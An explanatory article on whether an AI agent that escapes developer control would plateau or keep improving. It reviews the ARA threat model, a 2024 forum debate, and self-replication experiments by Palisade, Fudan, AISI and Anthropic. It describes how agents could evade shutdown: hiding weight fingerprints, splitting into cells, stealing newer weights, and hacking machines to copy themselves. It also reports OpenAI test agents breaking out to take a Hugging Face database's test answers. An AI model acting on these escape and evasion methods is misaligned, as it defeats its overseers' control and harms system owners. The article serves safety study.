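# Would an AI agent outside its developer's control stagnate or keep improving?

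## What does it mean for an escaped AI agent to plateau or to keep growing?

An escaped AI agent is one that runs on machines that neither its developer nor any authorised operator controls. Researchers have studied this possibility since at least 2023, mostly by testing whether an agent could survive on its own. After escaping, an agent might stay as capable as it was, improve slowly, or improve at an increasing rate. People disagree about this partly because they disagree about facts, such as how much computing power an agent could rent or steal, and partly because "growth" can mean either more agents or more capable ones. A population of agents could become a thousand times larger without any of them becoming more capable.

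### What an agent consists of

The core of a present-day agent is a large language model, a program that continues text. The model consists of its weights, which are numbers produced by training. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up about a terabyte, and anyone who has that file can run the model. Running a model to produce output is called inference. Training happens before inference, in two stages. Pretraining uses broad data and is very expensive. Post-training follows, costs less, and shapes the model's skills and behaviour. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's program send text to the model and receive its output.

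A model alone only produces text. It becomes an agent when someone adds a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes this loop for four agents built at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The scaffold sends the model a prompt containing a goal, such as "set up a Bitcoin wallet", and the kinds of action available. The model may write out some reasoning, and then names its next action. The scaffold carries out that action, such as running a command or opening a web page, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the task ends or the agent gets stuck. An agent's errors can therefore have consequences well beyond a single conversation, according to The Indian Express'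 *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*.

The distinction between model and scaffold matters because people can improve an agent without repeating pretraining. Kinniment and colleagues found that the quality of scaffolding and prompting had a large effect on what their agents could do. The released version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained further to be helpful and harmless, also completed a few more of their tasks than an early version. The early version had a much shorter prompt, however, so the further training may not explain the whole difference.

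### Where the model runs, and who can switch it off

An escaped agent may run on machines to which it or a human thief has copied its weights and scaffold. The developer then cannot shut it down. A cloud company can close an account and a hacked firm can wipe its servers, but each can stop only the copies on its own hardware, and one surviving copy of the weights is enough to restart the agent.

An agent can also leave the weights where they are, copy only its prompts and memory, and keep calling a commercial model through the API. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay from early 2026, describes how this could work with OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. A handful of text files, about 50 kilobytes in total, distinguishes one OpenClaw agent from another. In the essay's harmless example, a user tells her agent to copy itself to a hosting company. While she sleeps, the agent uses her login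 to create a server, downloads the OpenClaw software, copies its own text files across and starts the second instance. On a slow home connection, a megabyte of such files takes about a second to upload, while a terabyte of weights would take nine days.

An agent that doesn't carry its own model weights depends on other people's services. *Personality Self-Replicators* lists four ways to shut such an agent down. The hosting company can close the server, the model's provider can refuse its calls, payment services can cut off its money, and defenders can exploit security flaws in the scaffold. Each can fail, because servers can be hard to find, new cryptocurrency tokens are easy to issue, and programmers patch flaws. The provider's refusal looks like the strongest, since the text files do nothing without a model, but the agent can change providers. If it switches to an open-weight model on machines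 that it rents or steals, it has its own weights and no model provider can cut it off.

An agent can act on other people's machines while its model still runs on its developer's servers. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI models under test got out of an isolated environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, including the answers to the test. Those agents had not escaped by the definition used here, because OpenAI owned the machines they ran on and could turn them off.

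But OpenAI first had to notice the intrusion. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* dates the intrusion to 11–13 July and OpenAI's detection of suspicious activity to 19 July. The article also quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who said that the agents had come back and taken control of a large part of OpenAI's own computing too. If that is right, OpenAI for a while owned machines it did not control, and the boundary of "escaped" is less clear than the definition suggests. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI uses a broader term, loss of control, for any situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. This can happen while an agent is still running on its developer's computers.

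Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes four types of event: breaking in (gaining access to a system without authorisation), breaking out (leaving one's containment), full escape and insider infiltration. He expects people who confuse them to overreact to some and underreact to others. Writing in October 2026, he said that the first two had already happened and that full escape and insider infiltration were hypothetical but perhaps close. An agent that carries its own weights and runs on other people's machines falls under full escape. If Sourbut is right, there is no such agent to observe, so any view of how one would develop has to rest on controlled tests, ordinary AI research and theory.

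### From a yardstick to a threat model

The usual name for what an agent would need in order to last outside is autonomous replication and adaptation, or ARA: the ability to get resources, make working copies of oneself and cope with new obstacles without human help. Kinniment and colleagues split it into four abilities:

- making money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime;
- using money or other resources to get more computing power;
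- installing its own weights and scaffold on new systems, and making improvements to itself;
- recognising that a strategy has failed and adopting another.

Some self-improvement is thus part of the definition, though the definition does not fix how much.

Kinniment and colleagues tested how close AI agents were to autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). They chose twelve tasks they thought easier than ARA, so that an agent that failed most of them would be very unlikely to be capable of ARA. The four agents, built on GPT-4 and an early version of Anthropic's Claude, completed only four of the tasks between them: finding a password in a file system, making a phone call through an online service, listing the BBC's most-read articles and looking up a figure on Wikipedia. None managed to install a small open model on a rented server. One agent, told to ensure its scaffold always restarted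 after a crash, issued a command that would have shut the agent down if the real scaffold had been on that machine. The paper concluded that these agents were far from ARA, but that the tests gave little assurance about the next generation of models.

Escape was deliberately left out of the threshold, because weights might leak or be stolen, and a developer would still want to know what the model could do once it was out. The same passage describes the danger that agents, given years of running time and thousands or millions of copies, could spend their resources on more copies, faster computation, further training, better scaffolds and possibly more advanced successors.

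That sketch has since become a threat model, an account of how harm would come about that people use for planning. In 2024 researchers disagreed about whether such a population would matter much. In April 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests that, as *Personality Self-Replicators* notes, measures the copying of weights separately from abilities such as obtaining resources. The essay also urges hosting companies, model providers and financial services to plan now for agents that spread. Paul Christiano, who co-authored the 2023 paper, goes much further in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026). His lectures present the Hugging Face incident as following almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover, but without the ambition to take over fully. That is his interpretation of one event, and other specialists may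 well interpret it differently.

### Four things that can grow

A threat model has to describe how an escaped agent changes over time, not just whether it has crossed a threshold, so it must specify which quantity is being tracked.

The number of copies of the agent running at once is the easiest measure to picture. Its ceiling is the carrying capacity, the largest number that the available machines or income can support.

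An agent's computing power can grow without its population growing, because it could use new chips for training or to run existing copies faster, rather than to run more copies. Computing power is commonly measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 data-centre chip.

The ability of one copy means what a single instance can do with a fixed amount of time and computing power. It can improve through a better scaffold, more post-training, or distillation, which is training a smaller or weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. The agent could also switch to a better model that someone else has released or, at far greater expense, pretrain a new one.

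The last measure is the agent's ability relative to the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given time. This can fall even if the agent doesn't change, because AI labs keep developing better models. An escaped agent that supports itself through freelance work competes with newer models for jobs, and one that supports itself by hacking faces defenders who use newer models to find vulnerabilities before it does.

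The four can move in different directions at once. Suppose an agent needs sixteen H100s per copy, chiefly to hold its weights in memory, and it quantises those weights, storing each with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the memory for the weights to a quarter, so the same chips could hold about four times as many copies. The population would grow with no change in computing power, but each copy would be a little worse than before, both in itself and relative to the frontier.

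### The shapes of growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period, while exponential growth multiplies by the same factor. In faster-than-exponential growth, the factor keeps rising. Levelling-off growth starts much like exponential growth and slows as it nears a ceiling. The invented figures below start from 100 copies in each case. The linear row adds 100 copies a week, and the exponential row doubles every week. The next row multiplies by two in the first week, three in the second, four in the third and so on. The last row has a ceiling of 1,000 copies.

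| Week | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100 | 200 | 300 | 500 | 700 | 900 |
| Exponential | 100 | 200 | 400 | 1,600 | 6,400 | 25,600 |
| Faster than exponential | 100 | 200 | 600 | 12,000 | 504,000 | 36,288,000 |
| Levelling off | 100 | 182 | 308 | 640 | 877 | 966 |

Exponential growth follows dN/dt = rN, where N is the quantity and r is a constant rate. Growth that levels off follows dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K), where K is the carrying capacity, so growth slows toward zero as N approaches K. If r increases with N, growth is faster than exponential.

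After one week the four rows are almost the same, so an observer who had seen only the first doubling could not tell which curve the agent was on. That is a reason to study what drives each quantity instead of extending an early trend. The number of copies can grow exponentially because every copy can earn or steal the means to run another, but the supply of machines and income limits that growth. Ability could accelerate through research, since a more capable agent might be better at making agents more capable. Whether each improvement speeds up the next depends on the returns to research, which compare how much faster software improves when research effort rises with how much harder each further improvement becomes.

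Ability is also hard to plot because it has no natural unit. A score on the twelve tasks of 2023 cannot exceed twelve, however good the agent becomes. The length of the longest task an agent can finish has no such limit, so the same improvements might look like a plateau on one chart and exponential growth on another.

If one copy runs its own weights on sixteen H100s and the population doubles every week, after ten weeks there will be 1,024 copies on 16,384 chips. The copies all have identical weights and the same scaffold, so if the original could do four of the twelve tasks, each copy can do those same four. In the 2023 tests, Kinniment and colleagues set the models to always pick the most likely continuation. With that setting, identical copies facing an identical problem would tend to get stuck in the same failing loop.

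Running more copies of an agent can help if their choices vary. If a single attempt at a task has a one per cent chance of success, a hundred independent attempts have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, though this is useful only if the agents can tell which attempt worked. Extra copies do not help with a task that a single copy has no chance of completing. If the original agent matched the best models when it escaped, and the length of task that leading models can handle doubles every six months, then after a year each copy can handle tasks only a quarter as long as the best models can, however many copies there are.

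## Why do some expect stagnation and others runaway growth?

The fullest public exchange on this question began on 31 May 2024 with a post by Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who works at a Paris centre for AI safety. *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (Segerie, 2024) argued that people who work on AI safety were neglecting escaped agents. Richard Ngo, a researcher who has since left OpenAI, wrote the main objection, and others joined in. The Alignment Forum, where the post appeared, collects each participant's comments on pages such as *All of Richard_Ngo's Comments + Replies*, *All of Charbel-Raphaël's Comments + Replies* and *All of Jonathan Claybrough's Comments + Replies*.

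Both men held mixed views. Segerie was alarmed but expected the number of copies to level off. Although Ngo was not alarmed, he agreed that escaped superintelligences (AI systems far more capable than any human) would be terrible.

### From paying rent to losing control

Suppose a GPU, the kind of chip that models run on, costs $1 an hour. Segerie expects something like an exponential process once an agent can earn that much continuously and without help. But an agent that earns exactly $1 an hour can only keep itself running, so growth needs a surplus. If each copy earns $1.10, ten copies can pay for an eleventh, and the population grows until work runs short and earnings per copy fall to $1. Segerie doesn't spell out this mechanism, but he also thinks the number of copies will probably plateau. He thinks the plateau matters little, because the world would still be left with something like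 an endemic virus, which keeps circulating.

Segerie thinks the difficulty of removing an agent depends on how well it adapts. He expects early versions to be very dumb, and thinks society could stop them if they caused enough disruption. Full adaptation includes hiding successfully and resisting shutdown. For example, an agent might retrain itself very slightly so that its weights no longer match the digital fingerprint defenders use to recognise the file. If AI reaches that stage, he puts the probability of an irreversible process and a gradual loss of human control at 60 per cent. Asked how long there was, he guessed six months to five years. The upper end of that range falls in 2029.

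He calls the process irreversible for mostly practical reasons. Nobody can delete weights that are already on file-sharing networks. Turning off the internet would eventually starve cities. Even if every cloud company rebooted its machines, someone could download the model and restart it, or a copy could lie dormant on a home computer.

These are good reasons to think the file would be permanent, but that is already true of any popular open-weight model. They are weaker reasons to think a running population would be permanent, since it needs machines and money every hour. A fully adapted agent would be hard to remove almost by definition, because Segerie counts resistance to shutdown as part of full adaptation. The doubtful part of the argument is that the very dumb early versions would become fully adapted.

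Segerie first bridged that gap with natural selection, arguing that the copies that survive would be more capable and more inclined to preserve themselves. Ngo called a similar argument fairly weak, and copying alone may not be enough for evolution. *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, by LaBar, Adami and Hintze, gives computer viruses as an example of replicators that do not seem to evolve. Segerie then agreed that evolution is very slow compared with deliberate design. He said the main driver would instead be the open-source community, whose programmers have strong economic reasons to make agents cheaper to run and easier to spread over many machines. On this version of the argument, an escaped agent could improve without being good at research, but only as fast as it could pick up other people's work.

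### The objection from irrelevance

Ngo replied that autonomous replication and adaptation was "just not a very compelling threat model". His case has five premises:

- Escaped agents will operate at the fringes of society, constantly fighting off people who are trying to detect them and shut them down.
- They will have far less computing power than the leading AI laboratories.
- To stay relevant, they must still improve themselves as fast as the laboratories improve their models.
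- If they grow large enough to spend serious money, they must also fool the police and survive general scrutiny.
- Meanwhile people will deliberately run millions of other models, some perhaps with goals that nobody intended, on very sensitive tasks that include AI research itself.

Ngo concluded that escaped agents of roughly human or slightly superhuman ability are overrated as a threat compared with AI systems that subvert important human institutions. He thought researchers had introduced replication as an easily measured benchmark that roughly tracks other dangers, and that people had later mistaken it for a threat in its own right. He added that "Paul", presumably Paul Christiano, had expressed regret about this to him. The Hugging Face break-in fits Ngo's ranking of dangers, since OpenAI was running those agents itself.

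Even if all five premises are true, they show only that an escaped agent would fall behind, not that it would stagnate. All five could hold for an agent that improves every month. Ngo's argument is therefore about whether the agent would stay relevant, and most of the replies to it concern whether the agent could survive or keep up.

### Would people hunt escaped agents?

Ngo assumed that people would shut down autonomous AIs, but one commenter put the chance that humanity would hunt down and shut off all of them at only about 60 per cent. The commenter knew of no country that bans autonomous AIs that otherwise obey the law. The commenter argued that removing every such agent would require dozens of countries to agree, or cyberattacks inside the ones that refused. Agents that behaved like small companies and did no visible harm might never provoke that much effort. Segerie similarly expected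 people to react to an agent like ChaosGPT, which a user in 2023 had told to destroy humanity, but perhaps not to quieter ones, since rules strict enough to stop bad agents would also burden useful AI.

Hjalmar Wijk argued that even a determined hunt for such an agent might fail. An agent with money would have to obtain, set up and maintain chips while avoiding the people looking for it. It could pay people to buy chips in shops, or recruit them to found sham start-ups that order chips for it. It could also split into dozens or hundreds of cells with separate security, so that finding one would not lead defenders to the rest. Wijk compared this to insurgent groups and hacker networks, which have proved very hard to eliminate completely even when their opponents spent heavily.

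Ngo answered that much depends on the size of the operation. One that spends millions of dollars on computing is in effect a large criminal organisation, which the police have many ways to detect. The more labour the agents have, the easier they are to notice. He thought it would be hard to stop them committing crimes for money but relatively easy to stop them paying for computing power. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, doubted that stopping the payments would be easy, because it would mean controlling who can buy or rent ordinary eight-chip servers.

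Wijk and Ngo disagreed less than this suggests. Wijk claimed only that escaped agents of about human level might be difficult to shut down completely. He did not claim that they could obtain even 5 per cent of the world's GPUs, and he expected their position to worsen as producers handled newer chips with more care. So if the doubts about hunting agents down are right, they show that an agent could survive, but they are much weaker evidence that it could grow. Being small and divided keeps an agent hidden but also prevents it from gathering many chips in one place. Neither Wijk nor Ngo settled whether chips must be in one place to train a better model.

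### Would they be short of computing power?

Donald Hobson thought that an escaped agent might have more computing power than the laboratories, because they might try to stay within the law while the agent could use any computers it broke into. He suggested that an agent good at hacking could break into more than 90 per cent of the internet.

He did not say how an agent would do this, and the suggestion does not fit the rest of the dispute. An agent able to seize most of the internet would be much more capable than the agents Ngo was discussing. People would also certainly hunt for an agent that stole on that scale. An agent could more plausibly seize a smaller share, but that would leave the laboratories ahead.

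A remark in Segerie's original post is a stronger objection to this premise. He wrote that open-source developers are a bit behind on computing power but not that far behind on techniques, and he thought the outlook very bad if data or technique turned out to be the bottleneck. If data or technique is the bottleneck, an escaped agent could have far fewer chips than a laboratory, as Ngo assumed, and be held back less by the shortage. But if the bottleneck is computing power, even a very large number of copies trying to design a better model would soon run out of chips to test their ideas on.

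### Would they have to improve as fast as the laboratories?

Ngo assumes both that an agent has to keep pace with the laboratories and that it has to do so by improving itself. One commenter challenged the second assumption by asking why an agent with good hacking skills couldn't just steal the laboratories' progress. Such an agent would break into a developer's network, copy the newest weights and run them with its old scaffold and memory. Its ability would jump to roughly that of the stolen model without any research. If it repeated the theft over the years, it would improve at the laboratories' pace, in steps and with a delay.

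This reply is logically sound, but the agent would have to repeat the theft for every new generation of models, against defenders who already have the newest ones. Each new model might also need more chips than the last. The stolen model would have its own trained habits and goals, so the system that kept improving might not pursue what the original agent pursued.

Greenblatt disputed the claim about staying level. He agreed with Ngo that replication alone was not a compelling threat, and that escaped agents would probably lose a race against laboratories running at full speed. But governments and companies might want to slow down if AI looked dangerous enough. An agent that could already survive on its own could then overtake them with only a moderate ability to improve itself, including the ability to train a successor. Human projects are also easier to find and shut down than a project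 staffed by copies of an AI, because they need employees.

A slowdown has become less remote since that exchange. Chief scientists and co-founders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development.

Ngo replied that a world able to pause AI development could also easily throttle escaped agents. Greenblatt put the chance of this at maybe 60 per cent, which was too low to reassure him. He suggested that powerful AIs at large might make a serious attempt to slow AI development 20 per cent less likely to work. A full defence might require steps that organisations would refuse to take, such as releasing controlled agents to commit crimes and use up the opportunities before escaped agents could.

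A government could enforce a pause without being able to throttle escaped agents. A pause needs the compliance of a limited number of companies with known addresses and very large data centres, while throttling the agents means watching a great many sellers of chips and server time. But a government frightened enough to stop its own leading companies would probably also accept considerable inconvenience to catch the agents, and Ngo's reply relies on that political will.

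### Danger in itself and danger by comparison

Jonathan Claybrough suggested that people who disagreed should work through scenarios in a dialogue. Segerie welcomed the idea and listed questions he had deliberately left out of his post, including "Is this going to be exponential? Do we care?" The first question is factual, but much of the disagreement with Ngo is about the second, which concerns what counts as dangerous.

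An agent's absolute danger is the harm it can do to the world as it is. Its relative danger depends on how it compares with the frontier, and therefore on how much it adds to the risks people already take with their own models. The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose an escaped agent and the best laboratory models can both handle tasks of up to eight hours. The laboratories then double that length every six months, while the agent doubles it every twelve. After three years, the agent can handle tasks of 64 hours, eight times as long as at the start but only one eighth of the 512 hours the best models can handle.

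Segerie was mostly concerned with absolute danger. He wrote that an agent that never improved could still be around forever, and that people would die even though humanity's existence would not be threatened. Another commenter imagined damage to banking, encryption and trust online on the scale of a major solar flare, but did not expect an overall loss of control unless robots were also widespread. An agent could cause either kind of harm without improving after its escape, if it was already capable enough.

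Ngo thought the same outcome, a permanent nuisance that killed some people, was incredibly small next to the benefits of AI, and he called it a weak central point for such an alarming post. He compared the situation to a world in which the United States and China are racing towards a weapon far more destructive than nuclear bombs. North Korea's weapons programme could cause trouble in that world, but it would fall further behind, and if the two large powers found the will to stop, they could make North Korea stop as well. Segerie conceded that his talk of a point of no return, and of being doomed without a treaty, was "a bit too much", but he still thought it fair to say that there might be no way back from an agent that is very hard to stop.

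Hobson replied that a greater danger doesn't make a lesser one harmless. That is correct, but it doesn't refute Ngo, who was arguing about which danger deserves attention first.

An agent's falling behind stronger models protects people only if those models are themselves under control and someone uses them to defend the systems the agent attacks. A hospital with old software gets no protection from a frontier model it doesn't run, so an agent could fall further behind the laboratories every year and still do more damage each year. Conversely, an agent that matched the frontier might add little to the total danger if the laboratories were running millions of equally capable models they could not control.

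### The questions of fact

In the same discussion, Épiphanie Gédéon identified two key questions: whether an escaped agent's abilities and drive to take over would plateau or grow exponentially, and how long a takeover would then take. Gédéon was very unsure about the first and could imagine many scenarios in which the agent stagnates. But Gédéon found little comfort in a slow takeover, because people might not notice a quiet agent for most of that time and might be unable to remove it once they did.

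The first crux is too broad to test directly, but the arguments on both sides depend on narrower questions:

- Can copies keep earning or stealing more than they cost to run, with defenders looking for them and companies offering similar agents for hire?
- Is progress in AI limited mainly by computing power, or by data and technique?
- How quickly can an agent get hold of better models that other people have made, and can it afford to run them?
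- Can copies on scattered machines train a better model, or learn from their own work?
- Does selection among copies produce more capable agents, or only agents that are better at staying hidden?
- Does each improvement make the next one easier, and by enough to make up for having fewer chips than the laboratories?

If copies of the agent can earn enough to cover their costs but can't obtain better models or improve through their own research, the result is Segerie's endemic virus, a lasting population in which no copy is better than the original. An agent that could also download or steal better models would keep improving, but it would stay behind the developers of those models. To overtake the laboratories, an agent would have to make faster research progress than they do with less hardware, or keep improving while they slowed down.

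## Can present models copy themselves and run on scattered devices?

An escaped agent needs somewhere to run before it can improve. In 2023, Kinniment and colleagues tested four agents, and none managed to install even a small open model on a rented server. By May 2026, an open-weight model with 27 billion weights could break into test computers and leave working copies of itself on them in about a third of its attempts. However, it had a data-centre chip to run on, and the researchers had deliberately made the target computers vulnerable. Nobody has yet shown a model copying itself from start to finish on cheap household devices, which are often the easiest to take over.

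Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study by the AI company Anthropic, divide copying into five steps, which Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* lists:

1. find a target machine on the network;
2. gain the right to run programs on it;
3. transfer the weights and the software that goes with them;
4. start inference on the new machine;
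5. repeat the procedure from there.

Experimenters usually leave out one of these steps, supply tools for it or make it very easy, so a success rate means little unless we know which steps the agent did unaided. The last step turns copying into replication. If the new copy is less able than its parent and can't take over another machine, the process stops after one generation.

### Testing the skills one at a time

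In *RepliBench*, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested five advanced AI models for the UK's AI Security Institute. The 201 tasks covered four areas: acquiring resources, getting model weights out of the system that holds them, copying an agent onto new computers, and staying there. None of the models could fully replicate itself, but the models were getting better at parts of the process.

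In a write-up covering seven models, the AI Security Institute reports that they did consistently well at obtaining computing power, for example by navigating cloud companies' websites. They struggled with the skills that matter most for spreading, which are copying themselves onto machines and keeping their access. In one task, an agent has to deploy copies of itself across a network, and the test then checks whether a copy can do the same task.

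Models have improved quickly since. The institute's trends report of December 2025 put success on its self-replication tests at over 60 per cent, up from under 5 per cent two years earlier. These tests cover component skills, and the institute does not claim that a model which passed all of them could replicate from start to finish. An agent that completes each of five steps 60 per cent of the time, with no retries, completes all five only 8 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per step, it completes all five 59 per cent of the time. Steady progress on component skills can therefore look like a sudden jump in the ability to replicate.

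Before the institute published its tests, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had made the much bolder claim that two AI systems, one running on a Meta model, had copied themselves without human help (*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, 2024). At the time, OpenAI and Google rated their own flagship models at the lowest risk level for self-replication.

*Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, called the task rather trivial because it mostly required a model with a scaffold to copy a running instance of itself to another file system. This took roughly 30 steps of writing code and typing commands, which language models do well. The researchers also ran few trials. The critique acknowledged that the system had copied its weights and scaffold and had changed its approach after errors. Of the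 five steps, the Fudan agents transferred themselves and started up again, but they did not have to get into a defended machine.

In March 2025 the group reported that 11 of 32 systems had copied themselves. According to a summary in Fast Feed of an interview with the Fudan computer scientist Xudong Pan, the prompts included "prevent yourself from being killed", and some of the successful models had only 14 billion weights. Pan has since found that, with a little prompting, models will hack into remote computers and choose to copy themselves there to gain resources.

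The figure of 11 in 32 counts systems, not attempts, so it doesn't show how reliably any of them copied itself. Copying is also an obvious way for a model to follow an instruction to prevent its own death, so the Fudan work is better evidence that modest models can copy themselves than that they would do so unprompted.

### Breaking in and copying in one run

In May 2026, Palisade Research, a safety group in Berkeley, tested hacking and self-copying together. *Language models can autonomously hack* describes its experiments, in which an agent had to find and exploit a flaw in a web application, obtain login details and start an inference server on the compromised machine, with a copy of its scaffold and prompt. The researchers had planted the flaws, according to Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026). They told Qwen, an open-weight model family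 from the Chinese company Alibaba, to copy itself. GPT and Claude agents could not copy themselves because OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the weights, so the researchers had them install Qwen instead.

| Agent | Weights it installed | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen's | about 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 33% |
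| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | its own | 6–19% |

In the widely reported 81 per cent result, Opus 4.6 left behind a Qwen agent rather than a copy of itself, and that agent then has to make the next break-in with Qwen's abilities. An escaped frontier agent without its own weights could likewise start a population, but its members would be weaker than it is.

Qwen3.6-27B's 33 per cent is the more informative result, because the copy was as capable as the original. The model also beat a related model with more than four times as many weights, so file size is a poor guide to a model's ability. It ran on a single A100, an Nvidia data-centre chip one generation older than the H100.

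TokenFeed's *AI agents can now hack, spread and copy themselves fast* describes a chain in which the same model moved between computers in the United States, Canada, Finland and India, leaving a working copy in each country. Each hop took about 50 minutes, and nobody had told the agent which flaws to look for. If each hop succeeds one time in three, three hops in a row would succeed on the first try less than 4 per cent of the time. A long chain therefore takes many attempts, and failed attempts alert defenders.

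Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, said that the world was fast approaching a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. According to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, answered that such tests take place in environments "like soft jelly in many cases". He thought the results might look far less frightening on a company network with even moderate monitoring.

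Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* adds the objection that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network would create a lot of suspicious traffic. This is a serious obstacle for the largest models, but a much smaller one for a model with 27 billion weights, which takes up 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 14 at 4 bits. An agent can also have the new machine download an open-weight model from a public website, as ordinary developers do every day.

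### A worm that works out its own attack

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer without anyone's help. An ordinary worm carries ready-made attacks and fails on machines where none of them work. In June 2026, Nicolas Papernot and others published a preprint on a worm that uses a language model to plan an attack for each machine it encounters. Scientific American reports that the researchers kept the worm in an isolated virtual network and used an unnamed model that anyone can download. They also withheld some operational details to make misuse harder.

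CleverHans, the website of Papernot's laboratory, shows how the worm spread through one of these networks over seven days. The worm began as an agent on a single machine, and each machine it took over then attacked others. This spread is evidence for the fifth step, which the early Fudan work had left in doubt.

Individual attempts often failed. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, breaks down the results for a worm agent of this kind in issue 467 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (Clark, 2026).

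The agent detected a vulnerability about 80 per cent of the time, exploited it in about 53 per cent of those cases, and copied itself after 88 per cent of the successful exploits. Multiplying these rates gives Clark's overall figure of about 37 per cent. The agent had ready-made helper tools for the copying, so the 88 per cent overstates how well it could copy itself unaided.

A worm can spread despite a failure rate that would make most software unusable. If each attempt succeeds 37 per cent of the time and attempts are independent, a copy that tries three machines has a 75 per cent chance of capturing at least one. Hardware limited this worm. Zhou and Freeman describe the earlier work as copying weights across a cluster of GPUs, which few homes or offices have.

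### Running a model on fifteen television boxes

Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team published a study on 12 October 2026 that tested whether a replicating model needs expensive chips. They bought fifteen off-brand Android TV boxes, which turn a television into a simple computer, for about $55 each. Such boxes have at most about 4 gigabytes of memory. The study used Gemma4-26B-A4B, an open-weight Google model whose 26 billion weights take up 13 gigabytes even at 4 bits each.

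The researchers therefore split the model. A language model is a stack of layers, each of which does a calculation on the previous layer's output. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026), each box held two layers. The first box did its calculations and sent the result to the second, and so on. The model produced one token, a word or piece of a word, only after the fifteenth box had finished. Then the process started again for the next token.

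It worked, generating 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, a 100-word paragraph takes five or six minutes.

The study also tested whether a small model, Qwen3.5-9B (9 billion weights), could get inference running on hardware it had not seen before. The model succeeded on eight of nine types of machine. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* lists some of them, including small Nvidia boards, Apple computers, and data-centre accelerators made by Google and AMD. Someone creating conventional malware would have to write and test a version for each type.

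But setting up a new machine takes a lot of tokens. Zhou and Freeman estimated from the speeds they measured on the TV boxes that Qwen3.5-9B would need 28 to 51 hours to prepare one, and Gemma4-26B-A4B 71 to 150 hours. At 0.39 tokens a second, 71 hours is about 100,000 tokens. Tom's Hardware points out that a conventional worm can run on a suitable target within seconds.

These times are estimated for a model that reasons through every installation. Tom's Hardware suggests a hybrid in which ordinary code does the routine work and the model handles only unexpected events. An agent that had solved the problem for one kind of TV box could save its commands and reuse them on the next thousand. The estimates are therefore more convincing for the first machine of each type than for later ones.

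### Too large to fit, or too weak to finish

The researchers ran the full sequence on eight simulated Android devices on Google's cloud servers. They left a debugging port open on each, with no password, so that the agent didn't have to break in. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that Zhou and Freeman themselves call the results an upper bound on real-world success.

GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model with 744 billion weights, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. No other open-weight model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's help. Weaker models could ask a larger one for advice, but made no good use of this option.

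GLM-5.2 installed Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model from Meta, on each device instead of copying itself. GLM-5.2 takes up more than a terabyte, so it ran on a separate server. Tom's Hardware concludes that Anthropic "absolutely hasn't proven" that a small model can replicate by itself on household hardware. That criticism is right, and it also affects the study's claim about control. Zhou and Freeman warn that a replicator of this kind would have no central point to shut off, but in their test the server running GLM-5.2 was such a point. If someone had unplugged it, the eight copies of Llama would have remained, but the study didn't show that they could spread further.

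The study's central finding is that the models able to complete the sequence were too large for the devices. In these tests, the smallest model that succeeded had 744 billion weights, while the devices could hold a model of at most about 30 billion. Models small enough to fit could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they had to do them in sequence.

But in Palisade's test, Qwen3.6-27B, which also has under 30 billion weights, completed a sequence, including a break-in, a third of the time. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the tests used different targets, tools and scaffolds. They do suggest that how large a model must be depends on the device it targets. A model of 27 billion weights may be enough on a machine with a data-centre chip and a familiar operating system. The models in Anthropic's test were not capable enough for a television box,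 where the agent must fit a model into very little memory on an unfamiliar system.

Zhou and Freeman expect the gap to close soon. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many AI tests on a single scale, to measure how fast small models have been catching up with large ones. If that pace continues, a model of 30 billion weights or fewer will match GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026. Replicators that carry their own weights may be possible soon after. The Straits Times makes a stronger claim in *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, giving the end of 2026 as the date when small models would replicate autonomously.

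The trend is plausible, since small models have improved quickly, but the index is a weaker guide to whether a model can do this task. A small model may equal GLM-5.2 on general tests and still lose track during a long installation. The study's own small models failed this way, completing individual steps but not the whole task. Matching GLM-5.2 would also mean success only against devices with an open port. In November 2026 La Nouvelle Tribune still described the danger as theoretical, and no later experiment has been reported in which a small model completed the whole task on household devices.

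### Notes from one copy to the next

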